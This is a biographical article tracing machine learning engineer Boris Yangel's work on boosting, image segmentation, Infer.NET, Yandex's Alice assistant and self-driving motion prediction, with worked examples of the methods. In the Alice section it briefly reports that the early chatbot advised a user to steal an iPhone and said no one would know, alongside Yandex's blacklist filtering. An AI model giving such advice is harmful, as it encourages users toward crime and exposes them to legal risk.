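# Boris Yangel: a machine learning engineer's career at Yandex, Microsoft Research and Nebius

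## Who is Boris Yangel, and how did he come to machine learning?

Boris Yangel (Борис Янгель) is a machine learning engineer who studied at Moscow State University, worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, then moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge and later returned to Yandex. His early work was in computer vision and Bayesian inference, which uses observed data to update the probabilities of possible explanations. He later worked on neural networks for Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, and its self-driving cars. In a June 2024 copy of his GitHub profile, he lists the drug discovery company Charm Therapeutics as a former employer and gives his job as head of LLMs (large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots) at Nebius, an AI cloud company, in London.

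The facts of his career come from a few scattered records. One is *Boris Yangel*, a page he wrote during his Microsoft years for the alumni pages of the Bayesian methods group at HSE University in Moscow. Another is the page *Boris Yangel* in the computer science bibliography dblp, which has eleven entries from 2009 to 2025, or nine works not counting the preprints of two conference papers. The student of 2009 and the language model engineer of 2025 are almost certainly the same man. The e-mail address on the 2009 paper contains the handle hr0nix, as does the *Boris Yangel* profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, and that profile links to one of the 2025 papers.

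The fullest account of Boris Yangel's path into machine learning is an interview in Russian on the website of Moscow State University's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. Its print version gives no name or date. The interviewee led the search quality group in Yandex's image search, moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge to work on a program called Infer.NET, and credits the courses of Dmitry Vetrov, a machine learning researcher who taught at the faculty. The interview is very probably Yangel's, because his HSE page describes the same sequence of jobs and names Vetrov as his PhD supervisor. 2017 is a fair guess for the date, because the interviewee links to an article about a test of Alice, which Yandex launched in October 2017, and looks back over the seven years since he chose Yandex.

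Yangel was working at Yandex by 28 May 2015, according to the listing for *Probabilistic Programming*, a talk in Moscow that day.

| Employer | Dates | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex (image search) | about 2009–10 to 2012 | End: stated. Start: inferred from his two and a half years there |
| Microsoft Research, Cambridge (Infer.NET) | 2012 to about 2014–15 | Start: stated. End: inferred, as he stayed roughly as long as at Yandex |
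| Yandex (Alice, self-driving cars) | by May 2015, end unknown | Start: inferred from the listing of the talk |
| Charm Therapeutics | before June 2024 | Inferred from the GitHub profile |
| Nebius | by June 2024 | Inferred from the GitHub profile |

### Studies and a first paper

When asked which courses at the faculty had helped him with machine learning, Yangel first named Vetrov's, on machine learning and Bayesian inference, and said that Vetrov had made him love the field. He also spent a year at the School of Data Analysis, which Yandex runs. Together, these gave him most of the statistics he needed. He told Moscow State University that, most importantly, his teachers had taught him to make sense of unfamiliar subjects.

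He then began a PhD under Vetrov, with a thesis on image segmentation. It is unclear whether he finished the degree. He calls himself a PhD student on the HSE page and does not mention the degree in the interview.

His first paper came out in June 2009. Yangel (2009), in *Fast Weak Learner Based on Genetic Algorithm*, took on a practical nuisance: a popular way of training classifiers, called boosting, was very slow. Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, each only slightly better than a coin toss. Every weak classifier *w*ᵢ looks at an image *y* and votes +1 or −1 (face or no face, say), and the final answer is the sign of the weighted sum of votes:

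*s*(*y*) = sgn(Σ *α*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*y*))

In each round of training, the algorithm has to find the weak classifier with the smallest weighted error on the training images. In the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001, a weak classifier compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the picture (a "Haar feature"). The number of possible rectangles is huge, and trying all of them took Viola and Jones several weeks.

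Yangel replaced the exhaustive search with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. He encoded the position and size of a rectangle as a string of bits. The algorithm starts with a population of random strings. In each generation it crosses the best strings by swapping everything to the right of a random point, flips a random bit in some others, and keeps only the fittest. Fitness is one divided by the error. Other researchers had already used evolutionary search inside boosting, but each time they had designed the operators for one specific problem. Yangel wanted a general method that would work for any weak classifier with a fixed number of parameters.

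Yangel kept some parameters out of the evolution. A fast method can find the best brightness threshold and comparison direction for any given rectangle, so these didn't need to evolve. He also ran a separate search for each of the five feature types, because changing type mid-search could make the error jump. The running time then depends on the population size and the number of generations, and no longer on how many rectangles exist.

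On a face detection task, exhaustive search took 928.5 seconds per round, and the finished classifier misclassified 3.49% of the test images. A search with a population of 50 and ten generations took 2.8 seconds per round, about 330 times faster, with a test error of 3.56%. A much bigger search, with a population of 400 and forty generations, was still nine times faster than the exhaustive one and had the lowest error, 3.28%. A population of 100 did worse than one of 50, which suggests that these small differences in error are mostly noise, but the gain in speed is far too large to be noise.

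The second test's result is less certain. Yangel reported a speed-up of almost 5,200 times for a program that fits a face model to a photograph, but he never ran the exhaustive search, which would have taken about a year, so the baseline must be an estimate. His comparison of two genetic searches on the same task is more reliable. The quick one took a fiftieth of the time of the best one and made 1.2 times the error, and he suggested using quick settings for preliminary experiments. He also noted that the method cannot handle decision trees, which vary in size, and that it is no better than random guessing when a small change in the parameters changes the error unpredictably.

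### Image search and the shape of a giraffe

He joined Yandex in his fifth year at university and worked on image search for two and a half years, rising to head of the group responsible for search quality. He does not say what the group changed in the search engine. His published research from these years, on segmentation with Vetrov, was separate from this work.

In the simplest case, segmenting an image means marking every pixel as either object or background. Programs do this well when the object has crisp edges and differs in colour from its surroundings, but a giraffe in dry grass has neither advantage. People can still pick it out easily, partly because they know what giraffes look like. HSE's *Skeleton and elliptic shape models* describes the project's aim as giving the program some of that knowledge. Researchers call this a shape prior, which is a preference for outlines that resemble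 the expected object, fixed before the program processes the image.

Giraffes bend, so a fixed stencil that fits one pose fails on the next. Yangel and Vetrov started from a skeleton, the set of lines running down the middle of a shape, and simplified it to a stick figure with one straight stroke for the neck, one for the body and one for each leg, plus numbers for how thick the parts are. They presented a first version at a conference in 2011, in *Image Segmentation with a Shape Prior Based on Simplified Skeleton*. In their 2013 paper, *Learning a Model for Shape-Constrained Image Segmentation from Weakly Labeled Data*, they gave each stroke a constant width. They acknowledged that this made the description slightly poorer than in 2011, but it allowed them to use an algorithm that is sure to find the best solution, given enough time.

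Their model gives every combination of stick figure *s* and pixel labels *L* a penalty, called its energy, and the program looks for the combination with the lowest one. Leaving out the weights, the energy has four parts:

*E*(*L*, *s*) = shape penalty + colour penalty + mismatch between pixels and figure + boundary penalty

The shape penalty grows as the figure departs from typical proportions and angles, and it can grow faster for some joints than for others. Because horses may stand or run, the angle between body and legs can vary a lot, but the angle between neck and head should not. Rotating the figure or moving it across the picture adds no penalty.

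The mismatch term connects the figure to the pixels by treating a pixel near a stroke as probably part of the object and one far from every stroke as probably not. For a single stroke of width *b*, the model in effect gives a pixel at distance *d* from the centre line the probability exp(−4 ln 2 · *d*²/*b*²) of belonging to the object. For a leg ten pixels wide, the probability is 1 on the centre line, one half at the edge of the leg, five pixels out, and one sixteenth ten pixels out. Colour and visible edges can still override the figure, so the result follows the animal's real outline rather than the rounded shapes of the strokes.

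Finding the lowest energy is hard because there are so many possible figures. For any one figure, though, a standard method called a graph cut quickly finds the best pixel labels. The program can therefore search by changing the figure, for example by lengthening a leg or turning a neck, and scoring each version by its best labelling. This approximate search usually took less than a minute per image and often came very close to the best solution, though on some images it got stuck on a wrong one. The exact algorithm, which rules out whole families of figures at a time, sometimes took hours and on some images never finished.

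The "weakly labeled data" in the title refers to training pictures that take less work to label. Usually, someone has to trace the object in every training picture pixel by pixel to train a segmentation model. At the size Yangel and Vetrov used, about 140 by 140, each picture has almost 20,000 pixels. They asked only for the stick figure, which a person can draw with a few strokes. The training procedure then alternates between two steps. First it fills in the most plausible pixel labels for the drawn figures. Then it adjusts the model's weights so that each drawn figure, with its labels, scores better than every other figure, by a margin that increases with how wrong the other figure is. Training usually settled after five to seven rounds, and the filled-in labels tended to end up close to the true ones.

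They tried this on photographs of giraffes and on artificial pictures of a capital letter E in the same colours as the background, so that only shape and edges could help. On new images the program placed the figure correctly, and its segmentations were much better than those from colour and edges alone. But the evidence is a row of example pictures, with no accuracy score over a whole test set, so the method's failure rate is unknown.

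### Microsoft Research and Infer.NET

By the time that second paper appeared, Yangel had left Yandex. He told the interviewer that he wanted new challenges, and to live abroad and work with leading researchers. He applied to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, went through a series of interviews, and joined Christopher Bishop's group there in 2012. He spent much of the first year improving his English. He joined as a developer, rose to senior developer, and worked on the inference engine of Infer.NET.

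Microsoft's *Infer.Net* (2018) describes the software as a framework for running Bayesian inference in graphical models, which represent uncertain quantities and the links between them. Bishop, the head of the group, explained the thinking behind such tools in *Model-Based Machine Learning*. He wrote that researchers usually adapt a new problem to fit an algorithm they already know, and proposed that they instead describe the problem in a compact modelling language and generate the matching machine learning code from that description.

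In an invented example, someone has the username "annabell" and we want to infer her first name. She is either Anna (probability 0.7) or Ann (0.3), and her surname, independently, is either Bell (0.8) or Abell (0.2). Only two combinations produce this username: Anna Bell, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and Ann Abell, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The other two would give "annaabell" and "annbell", so we drop them and rescale. The probability of Anna rises from 0.7 to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. With Infer.NET, a programmer writes only the steps that generate a username (pick a first name, pick a surname, join them) and supplies the observed username, and the software computes the probability of each first name.

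The example uses text because text was Yangel's own contribution. Most probabilistic models handle only numbers. A model cannot list a probability for every possible string, as it can for four combinations of names, because there are infinitely many strings. Yangel described a way around this in *Belief propagation on strings*, a design note for Infer.NET from November 2013. In belief propagation, the parts of a model pass each other messages that summarise what each part implies about its neighbour. Yangel represented these messages as weighted finite automata. These are simple finite machines that read a string letter by letter and give it a number, so one machine can cover an infinite set of strings.

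To pass a message through an operation such as joining two strings, he used a related device, the transducer, which assigns a number to a pair of strings. To recover the first name from the username, the transducer copies the opening letters and drops the rest, with the weight that the surname model gives to the dropped part. It can copy "anna" and drop "bell" with weight 0.8, or copy "ann" and drop "abell" with weight 0.2. Multiplying these weights by the prior probabilities of the first names, 0.7 and 0.3, gives the 0.56 and 0.06 from above. Yangel worked out similar rules for extracting part of a string and for checking whether one string contains another at a given position.

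The note is six pages of definitions and formulas. *Belief Propagation with Strings*, a longer treatment by Yangel, Tom Minka and John Winn, adds results on extracting information from text and on computational biology, with strings and numbers in the same model. Microsoft published it in February 2017, about two years after Yangel left, but the file name ends in 2014, so he very likely did the work in Cambridge. His dblp page omits it, which gives the impression that the giraffe paper was all he wrote there.

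Yangel thought he had learned a great deal at the Cambridge lab, which he said had more or less invented Bayesian machine learning. People who had worked in the field for fifteen years knew many tricks and obscure algorithms that never get into papers. But he preferred the way colleagues spoke to each other at Yandex. He told Moscow State University that people there say openly when a colleague is wrong, which he found much more effective. In Cambridge, he said, people had to be polite, and anyone who spoke his mind looked like "a barbarian". He also described the Cambridge staff as much older on average and less driven. These are his impressions of a single lab, and he was working for Yandex again when he gave them.

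Yangel had begun to find Cambridge a little boring, a small town where not much happened. His former managers at Yandex had kept in touch, and he slightly knew the company's new chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin. Parakhin invited him back as a lead developer to work on neural networks. Yangel had some reading to do, but he already knew the mathematics. Although Yandex had hired him for neural networks, his talk at the Moscow colloquium in May 2015 was still about probabilistic programming, which means writing a model as a program with random choices in it and leaving the inference to software like Infer.NET.

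## What did he do on Yandex's voice assistant Alice?

Alice did not exist yet when Yangel gave that talk. Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, told a company conference in May 2018 that work on the assistant had begun about two years earlier, around the middle of 2016. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Arkady Volozh, Yandex* (2018), Volozh at first thought it was just another experiment, a demo of how well the company's software handled text. Yangel had been back for at least a year when work on Alice began, and he probably spent that time on some other use of neural networks, though it is not known which.

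By the time Moscow State University interviewed him, he had risen from lead developer to head of a group of ten people working on Alice. He did not say which part of Alice the group was building. He called the project very interesting and ambitious, and planned to stay at Yandex for the time being to see what came of it.

He was more definite about the method. When the interviewer called neural networks one of the effective approaches to analysing ordinary language, he said they were the most effective so far. They could, for example, extract the meaning of a sentence, and he said a dialogue system would not get far without that kind of analysis. A few years earlier, he had used automata and transducers to work out by hand how a Bayesian model should handle text. A neural network doesn't need such rules, but it needs a great many examples, and Yandex had more than 50 million users a month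 to learn from.

Yandex released a beta version of Alice in May 2017 and launched the assistant on 10 October 2017, in its search app for iOS and Android and in a test version for Windows. Yandex added the chit-chat engine, the part of Alice that handles open-ended conversation, after the beta release.

### From a spoken request to a reply

A voice assistant of that time was a chain of separate programs, each with a narrow job. The fullest description of Alice's chain is 54origins' *how alice works*, an unsigned and undated summary from outside Yandex. It is consistent with Yandex's public statements, but some details may come from a later version than the October 2017 one.

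The first step was speech recognition, in which Yandex's SpeechKit software turned the sound into text. Yandex (2017) said in its launch announcement that the software's accuracy was near the human level, as measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone asks "Where can I grab a coffee nearby?" and the software writes "toffee" instead of "coffee", it gets one word in seven wrong, an error rate of about 14%. Dropping the "a" would count as the same size of error, although the request would still be clear.

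A program called an intent classifier then worked out what kind of request the text contained. It used the nearest neighbours method, which compares a new sentence with examples that people have labelled (as questions about the weather, say) and gives it the label of the most similar ones. Developers can add a new kind of request to such a system just by adding examples of it.

Next, a semantic tagger picked out details such as a place or a date. The tagger was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. It produced several possible readings of the sentence, which the system re-weighted according to the conversation so far.

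The details went to the dialogue manager, which had a form for each kind of request and filled in the relevant one from what the user said, sometimes over several turns. It then used the completed form to produce a reply, which speech synthesis read out in a voice based on Tatyana Shitova's. She had voiced the AI system in the Russian version of the film *Her*.

One example in the launch announcement depends on memory. The user asks where to get a coffee nearby, and Alice recommends a café. The user then says "Great, how can I get there?" and Alice gives directions on Yandex's maps, although nothing in the second sentence identifies the destination. Yandex did not explain the steps, but in the design that 54origins describes they would go roughly like this:

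1. The classifier labels the opening question as a search for a place. The tagger marks "coffee" as the thing wanted and "nearby" as the location.
2. The dialogue manager fills in the form (what: coffee; where: close to the user), looks up a café and stores the result.
3. The classifier labels the follow-up as a request for a route. The route form has two blanks, a start and a destination.
4. The user's own position fills the first blank. The tagger marks "there" as the destination, but the word carries no address, so the dialogue manager takes the address of the stored café.
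5. With both blanks filled, the dialogue manager requests a route from the map service.

Without the stored result, the assistant would have had to ask where the user wanted to go.

In Yandex's other example, the user leaves out even more. Someone asks about the weather in Moscow and then says "And what about Peter?" Peter is Russian slang for St Petersburg, and the question does not mention weather. The weather form can stay open while the city changes. It would also help that the tagger keeps several readings, because "Peter" by itself could be a man's name, but the weather form has a blank for a city and none for a person.

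In 2017, neural networks did only part of this work. According to 54origins, the dialogue manager used no machine learning. In *Voice technologies* (2019), Alexander Krainov, who headed Yandex's machine intelligence lab, told companies that wanted to automate their call centres that simple rules were still more stable than machine learning for managing most of a dialogue. This doesn't contradict Yangel, who had praised neural networks for analysing text but had not claimed that they should also decide what the assistant does next.

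### The chit-chat engine

Many things people say to an assistant fit no form. When the intent classifier had low confidence about a sentence, another classifier sent it to either the search engine or the chit-chat engine.

Yandex presented free conversation as the thing that set Alice apart from other major assistants, which it described as limited to predefined scenarios. A reader today might picture an early chatbot of the ChatGPT kind, composing its answers word by word. The engine that 54origins describes did something simpler and picked the best reply from a set of candidates. It had two encoders, neural networks that turn a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One encoded the conversation so far and the other encoded a candidate reply. The engine scored each candidate by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

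cos(*c*, *r*) = (*c* · *r*) / (|*c*| |*r*|)

Here *c* is the vector for the conversation and *r* the vector for the reply. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders so that a conversation and a fitting reply score high.

Suppose, in an invented example with two numbers per vector, that a user complains of not being able to sleep, and the encoder turns this into (0.6, 0.8). The candidate reply "Try counting sheep" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and "The shop shuts at nine" has (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products. The first reply scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Scoring is fast because a reply's vector does not depend on the conversation, so a system can compute the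 vectors for all its replies in advance.

*NPFL099 2019 10 chatbots* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Charles University, explains that training such a network requires bad replies as well as good ones, but recorded conversations contain only good ones, the replies people actually gave. Paying people to label bad replies is expensive. Picking replies at random is cheap but inefficient, and a random reply may be a good one. It is not known how Yandex dealt with this.

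According to Krainov, Yandex trained its system for general conversation on millions of dialogues from the internet and books, using a neural network with more than 70 layers, boosted trees and "multi-objective optimization". Boosted trees are decision trees combined by boosting, which Yangel had tried to speed up in his first paper. Krainov didn't explain how these parts fitted together. Search engines often use boosted trees to merge many signals into one ranking, and the trees probably did the same here, with the network's score as one of the signals. Multi-objective optimization means training for several goals at once. Relevance alone would be a poor goal for small talk, since "I don't know" is a relevant answer to almost anything.

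Parakhin showed Alice to Vladimir Putin in September 2017 and told him that its answers were not programmed in advance and that the same question could get different ones, according to Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* (2017). Both statements can be true of an engine that only selects from sentences people have already written, because nobody at Yandex had to write an answer to a particular question and the choice could change with the conversation. Parakhin later told the 2018 conference that the technology behind the replies, which Yandex called Turing, took account of the user's previous exchanges with Alice, according to Realnoe Vremya.

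The early conversations look very much like the work of such an engine. When one user asked about football, Alice said it loved CSKA, a Moscow club, then predicted that Zenit of St Petersburg would win the championship. Asked about Spartak, another Moscow club, it replied "Our name is Zenit!", a chant of Zenit's fans. Each reply suits its question, but together they make no sense as one supporter's opinions. The Charles University slides list poor consistency among the problems of chatbots that select their replies, along with the inability to produce a sentence that is not already in the stock.

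Alice also gave harmful advice. When a user wanted a new iPhone and had no money, it suggested stealing one and added that no one would know. Misha Bilenko, Yandex's head of machine intelligence, described the safeguards in Chatbots Magazine's *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017). His team filtered replies with blacklists of words and phrases, and users could flag bad replies that got through, which gave the algorithms more examples of what to avoid. He admitted that problems would still arise. A blacklist would not easily catch the iPhone reply, because "no one will know" is harmless in most conversations and becomes bad advice only after a suggestion of theft.

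Even so, by May 2018 Alice was handling tens of millions of interactions a day, according to Yandex's *An update on our intelligent assistant Alice* (2018). That figure covers everything from alarms to taxi orders, so the share of chit-chat is unclear. Volozh said that engineers had seen about six months earlier that Alice worked better than anyone had expected. Conversations with Alice also gave Yandex more training data for its speech recognition, as Bilenko pointed out in *Alice Skills Platform* (2018).

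It is hard to tell how much of Alice was Yangel's own work. Denis Filippov headed speech, and Yangel spoke only of text and dialogue, so his group very likely worked on some part of the processing between speech recognition and the reply. That could be the intent classifier, the tagger or the chit-chat engine, all of which fit his remark about extracting meaning. The chit-chat engine is perhaps the most likely, since it relied most heavily on neural networks, but this is a guess. Yandex left public explanations of Alice to more senior people such as Parakhin, Bilenko and Krainov.

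### Did he work on YandexGPT?

The evidence does not support crediting Yangel with YandexGPT, the large language model that Yandex added to Alice in May 2023, although he later ran language model work at Nebius. When Yandex (2023) made Alexey Gusakov chief technology officer of its search business, it credited the model to work under Gusakov's leadership. Yandex's announcement of the new Alice does not mention Yangel.

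Yangel's work on the earlier Alice does not amount to work on YandexGPT, which writes new text, while the old chit-chat engine ranked existing sentences. Yandex trained YandexGPT first on a wide range of books, articles and websites, and then on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers collected through crowdsourcing and by a team of AI trainers. Unlike the earlier Alice, the first version did not take previous responses into account, so it could not have handled a follow-up like the one about the café. Yandex later put YandexGPT 3 into Alice and described the result as the first assistant "fully powered by a large language model". Alice now runs on a newer family of models called Alice AI, which Yandex introduced in October 2025.

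Yangel could have contributed to YandexGPT without public credit. But he had since moved to Yandex's self-driving cars, and he may have left the company by May 2023.

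## What did he contribute to Yandex's self-driving cars?

Yangel worked on motion prediction, which means forecasting where nearby cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds so that a self-driving car can plan around them. He co-authored three papers on the subject and helped run an international contest that used Yandex's driving data.

Yandex unveiled its first self-driving prototype on 30 May 2017, the same month it released the beta of Alice (Yandex, 2017). Yangel was still working on Alice when Moscow State University interviewed him, probably late in 2017. He must have moved to self-driving cars by about the middle of 2020, because the first of the three papers appeared at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference with a June deadline. Neither the exact date of the move nor his job title is public.

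The clearest description of his role is on the team page of the 2021 Shifts Challenge. Yandex Research lists him as an organiser who worked on the competition's design and on the vehicle motion prediction data and baselines, the reference models that entrants had to beat. He was the only one of the five organisers whose duties included the driving data.

### Why one scene has several futures

A self-driving car cannot change its speed instantly, and braking hard is uncomfortable for the passengers and sometimes dangerous. It therefore has to choose a path now that will still be clear in a few seconds. But other drivers don't always show what they are about to do. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who reaches a T-junction without indicating, so nobody outside that car can know whether it will turn left or right.

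A model that predicts a single path does badly here. If half the drivers in its training data turned left and half turned right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two, straight ahead and off the road. Motion prediction models therefore usually output several trajectories (paths with a time attached to each point), each with a probability.

The usual way to score a trajectory is its average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted position *p̂* and the true position *p* over *T* moments:

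ADE = (1/*T*) Σ |*p̂*ₜ − *p*ₜ|

In this invented example, a car drives straight at 10 metres per second, and a model predicts that it will either drift to one side (A) or drive straight a little more slowly (B). Positions are in metres.

| Time | True position | Prediction A | Error of A | Prediction B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 m | (9, 0) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (20, 3) | 3 m | (18, 0) | 2 m |
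| 3 s | (30, 0) | (30, 6) | 6 m | (27, 0) | 3 m |

The ADE is 3 metres for A and 2 metres for B. Researchers often report only the minADE, the error of the model's best guess, which is 2 metres here. If the model gave A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, the weighted ADE would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 metres. The minADE ignores these probabilities, so a model can do well on it by scattering its guesses widely.

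### PRANK: choosing from stored trajectories

A network that generates a trajectory from scratch can produce one that no car could follow, and this can confuse the software that plans the drive. Biktairov, Stebelev and colleagues (2020), in *PRANK*, dealt with this by ranking trajectories instead (the name stands for "motion prediction based on ranking"). Their method works roughly like this:

1. Before the drive, a neural network turns each trajectory in a large stock into a vector.
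2. During the drive, the software draws a bird's-eye picture of the surroundings of each road user. A convolutional neural network, a type that detects patterns in images, turns the picture into features of the scene.
3. The software looks for the stored trajectories whose vectors best match the scene. The better the match, the more probable the trajectory.

Computing the vectors in advance makes the search fast enough for real-time use, as with the replies of Alice's chit-chat engine. If the stock contains only realistic trajectories, the model cannot predict an impossible one. It can also give the planner the probability of a particular trajectory, which many networks that generate trajectories cannot easily do. However, it cannot predict a manoeuvre unlike any in the stock.

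Biktairov and his co-authors tested PRANK on Yandex's own data and on Argoverse, a public collection of recorded traffic. They called the results competitive, which usually means close to the best methods of the time without clearly beating them. Outsiders could compare only the Argoverse results, because Yandex's dataset was private.

### Shifts: driving in unfamiliar conditions

Heavy snow fell the night before Yandex first demonstrated its self-driving cars, making the test range unrecognizable. The cars had never encountered snow before, but they handled it, according to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*. This is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

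Malinin and his co-authors built a dataset for studying it, with three tasks taken from Yandex's services. For each task, they tested models on familiar data, similar to the training data, and on shifted data. The table gives results for their ensembles, groups of models that predict together.

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting temperature | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | Snowy and polar climates, May to July | Typical error rose from 1.5 to 2.4 °C |
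| Translating English into Russian | News | Reddit posts with slang and poor grammar | BLEU, a quality score, fell from 30.1 to 21.5 |
| Predicting vehicle motion | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with some rain or snow | minADE rose from 0.73 to 0.92 m |

Yangel worked on the vehicle part, which was the largest public dataset of its kind at the time. It has 600,000 scenes from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States, with more than 1,600 hours of driving. Each scene lasts ten seconds, and the model has to predict the last five from a detailed map and the movement in the first five. Contestants trained their models on dry days in Moscow and could check them on shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The final test used Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so nobody could do well just by adapting a model to the cities in the development data.

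No company can collect data on every road in every kind of weather, so even a good model will sometimes be wrong. Malinin and colleagues argued that the model should at least report high uncertainty in those cases, so that the car can drive more cautiously or ask a remote operator for help. Some uncertainty never goes away, as at the T-junction, but some comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. An ensemble can help detect the second kind. Its models are trained separately, and if their predictions for a scene differ, they probably weren't trained on enough scenes like it. Yangel was already familiar with quantifying uncertainty from his Bayesian training.

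The baselines for the vehicle task were ensembles of two kinds of network that learn by imitating recorded driving. Both did worse in the unfamiliar cities. The more elaborate network had the lower minADE, but the simpler one had the lower weighted ADE on shifted data, 1.30 metres against 1.75. This is probably because the elaborate network spread its predictions more widely, which helps at a junction but hurts on a straight road.

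Their uncertainty scores flagged many of the worst predictions but barely separated familiar scenes from shifted ones. To test the scores, the researchers replaced the model's predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain ones, and tracked how quickly the average error fell. The area under this curve was 0.26 for the simpler ensemble, while random scores would have given about 0.54, half of its full weighted error of 1.08. When used to detect shifted scenes, the same scores reached only 52% on a measure where guessing gets 50%, perhaps because traffic is so hard to predict even in Moscow. A car relying on this ensemble might slow down in a difficult scene but could not reliably detect that it was in an unfamiliar city.

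Fifty participants from 13 countries entered the first phase of the contest, and 17 teams and individuals took part in the final phase, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. Pustynnikov (2021) reported a significant improvement on the vehicle baselines in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* and came second, behind Alexei Postnikov. Nobody beat the benchmark in the translation track.

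### Kraken: two road users at once

The forecasts described so far treat each road user separately, which fails when their paths cross. Suppose two cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and a model gives the first a 0.6 chance of driving through and the second a 0.5 chance. In reality, one of them nearly always gives way. But if the two decisions were independent, both cars would drive through and collide with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

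*Kraken* (Antonenko, Konev and colleagues, 2023) starts with a separate forecast for each road user and then corrects these forecasts. Its main input is a bird's-eye picture of a 300-by-300-metre area, showing lanes, speed limits, traffic lights, crossings and every road user's position and speed. An LSTM, the type of network that Alice's tagger used, processes each road user's past movement. Kraken then predicts six possible trajectories, or modes, for each one.

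The Mode Transformer, the first component named in the paper's title, works on these six modes before they become trajectories. A transformer is a neural network in which every element can use information from the others. Here it adjusts each mode using information from the others, so that together they cover the possible futures better. It cut the minADE from 0.76 to 0.67 metres on the validation data.

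The second component, Greedy Mode Processing, removes near-duplicates. Suppose the modes are a path straight ahead with probability 0.35, two almost identical right turns with 0.30 and 0.20, and a left turn with 0.15. The procedure starts with the most probable mode, the path straight ahead, and finds no duplicates. It then merges the two right turns and adds their probabilities, so the right turn moves to the top of the list with 0.50.

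For a pair of road users, Kraken combines each of the first one's six trajectories with each of the second one's and multiplies their probabilities. It removes the combinations that would end in a collision, then merges near-duplicates among the rest. At the junction above, this removes the case in which both cars drive through. After rescaling, the probability that the first car goes alone is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The probabilities that the second car goes alone and that both wait are about 0.29 each.

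This fix is simple, but real cars do sometimes collide, and Antonenko and colleagues warned that a model that rules out collisions completely could make a self-driving car less safe. Kraken also handles only two road users together, so it would not fully solve a junction with four cars waiting.

They tested it on data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which asks for forecasts up to eight seconds ahead. Waymo ranks models by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls inside a box around the true position, and a model scores higher when its hits are among its most probable predictions. In October 2021 Kraken was first on the leaderboard for pairs of interacting road users, with 0.165 against 0.119 for the runner-up, Scene Transformer. It was second on the leaderboard for single road users, with 0.365 against 0.401 for MultiPath++.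 These public leaderboards had stayed open after Waymo's official 2021 motion prediction contest, which another model, DenseTNT, won.

Part of Kraken's lead came from fitting the scoring rules. Without Greedy Mode Processing, which merged duplicate trajectories, its mAP for single road users fell from 0.365 to 0.329 on the validation data, but its minADE was very slightly better. The merging had raised the mAP without making the trajectories more accurate. On the pairs leaderboard, Scene Transformer had a lower minADE than Kraken, 0.98 metres against 1.04. Kraken's result was still strong for a team of four, but it is hard to tell from Waymo's benchmark how much the model would have helped a Yandex car.

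The scores are also five years old. Researchers have since largely replaced models that use bird's-eye pictures with ones that take in the coordinates of lanes and road users directly, as MultiPath++ already did, and many newer models forecast a whole scene jointly. By 2025 several companies were also training single networks that go from camera images to a driving plan. An undated job advertisement from Yandex describes work on reinforcement learning, in which cars learn from the results of their own driving. But Porokhin (2026), in *Review of Methods for Solving the Motion Prediction Problem for Autonomous Vehicles*, a student conference paper, still treats prediction, the task Yangel worked on, as a separate part of the car's control system that estimates a set of plausible futures.

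### His share of the papers

Yangel probably supervised both PRANK and Kraken. He is listed last on both papers, the place usually given in machine learning to the senior person who supervised the work, and neither list is alphabetical. He also submitted the PRANK preprint. The first authors, Yuriy Biktairov and Daniil Antonenko, probably did most of the hands-on work. It isn't clear from the order of names who came up with the ranking method or the Mode Transformer.

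*Shifts* also lists him last of its sixteen authors, but the conference version orders almost everyone after Malinin alphabetically, so his position comes from his surname. The contest's team page is better evidence of what he did. It credits him and German Chesnokov with both the vehicle data and the baselines, and names three other people who worked only on the baselines.

Kraken came out in December 2023, but it lists all four authors' affiliation as "Yandex Self-Driving Group (as of October 2021)", the month of the leaderboard results. Yangel may therefore have left Yandex before the paper came out.

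## What has he done since leaving Yandex?

After leaving Yandex, Yangel joined Charm Therapeutics, a drug discovery company in London, and then Nebius. In the middle of 2025 he moved to Humanoid, a London start-up that builds human-shaped robots, where he is Head of AI.

He probably left Yandex in 2022. When Humanoid announced his appointment, it said he had spent over seven years at Yandex as a staff engineer, leading teams that worked on language understanding and on self-driving cars. Those years must be his second spell at the company, which had begun by May 2015. If so, he had very likely left before Yandex released YandexGPT in May 2023.

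### Charm Therapeutics

Charm uses deep learning to look for new drugs, particularly against cancer. According to GeekWire, its founders are David Baker, head of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, and Laksh Aithani, a former machine learning engineer who became chief executive. Charm launched publicly in 2022 with $50 million from investors.

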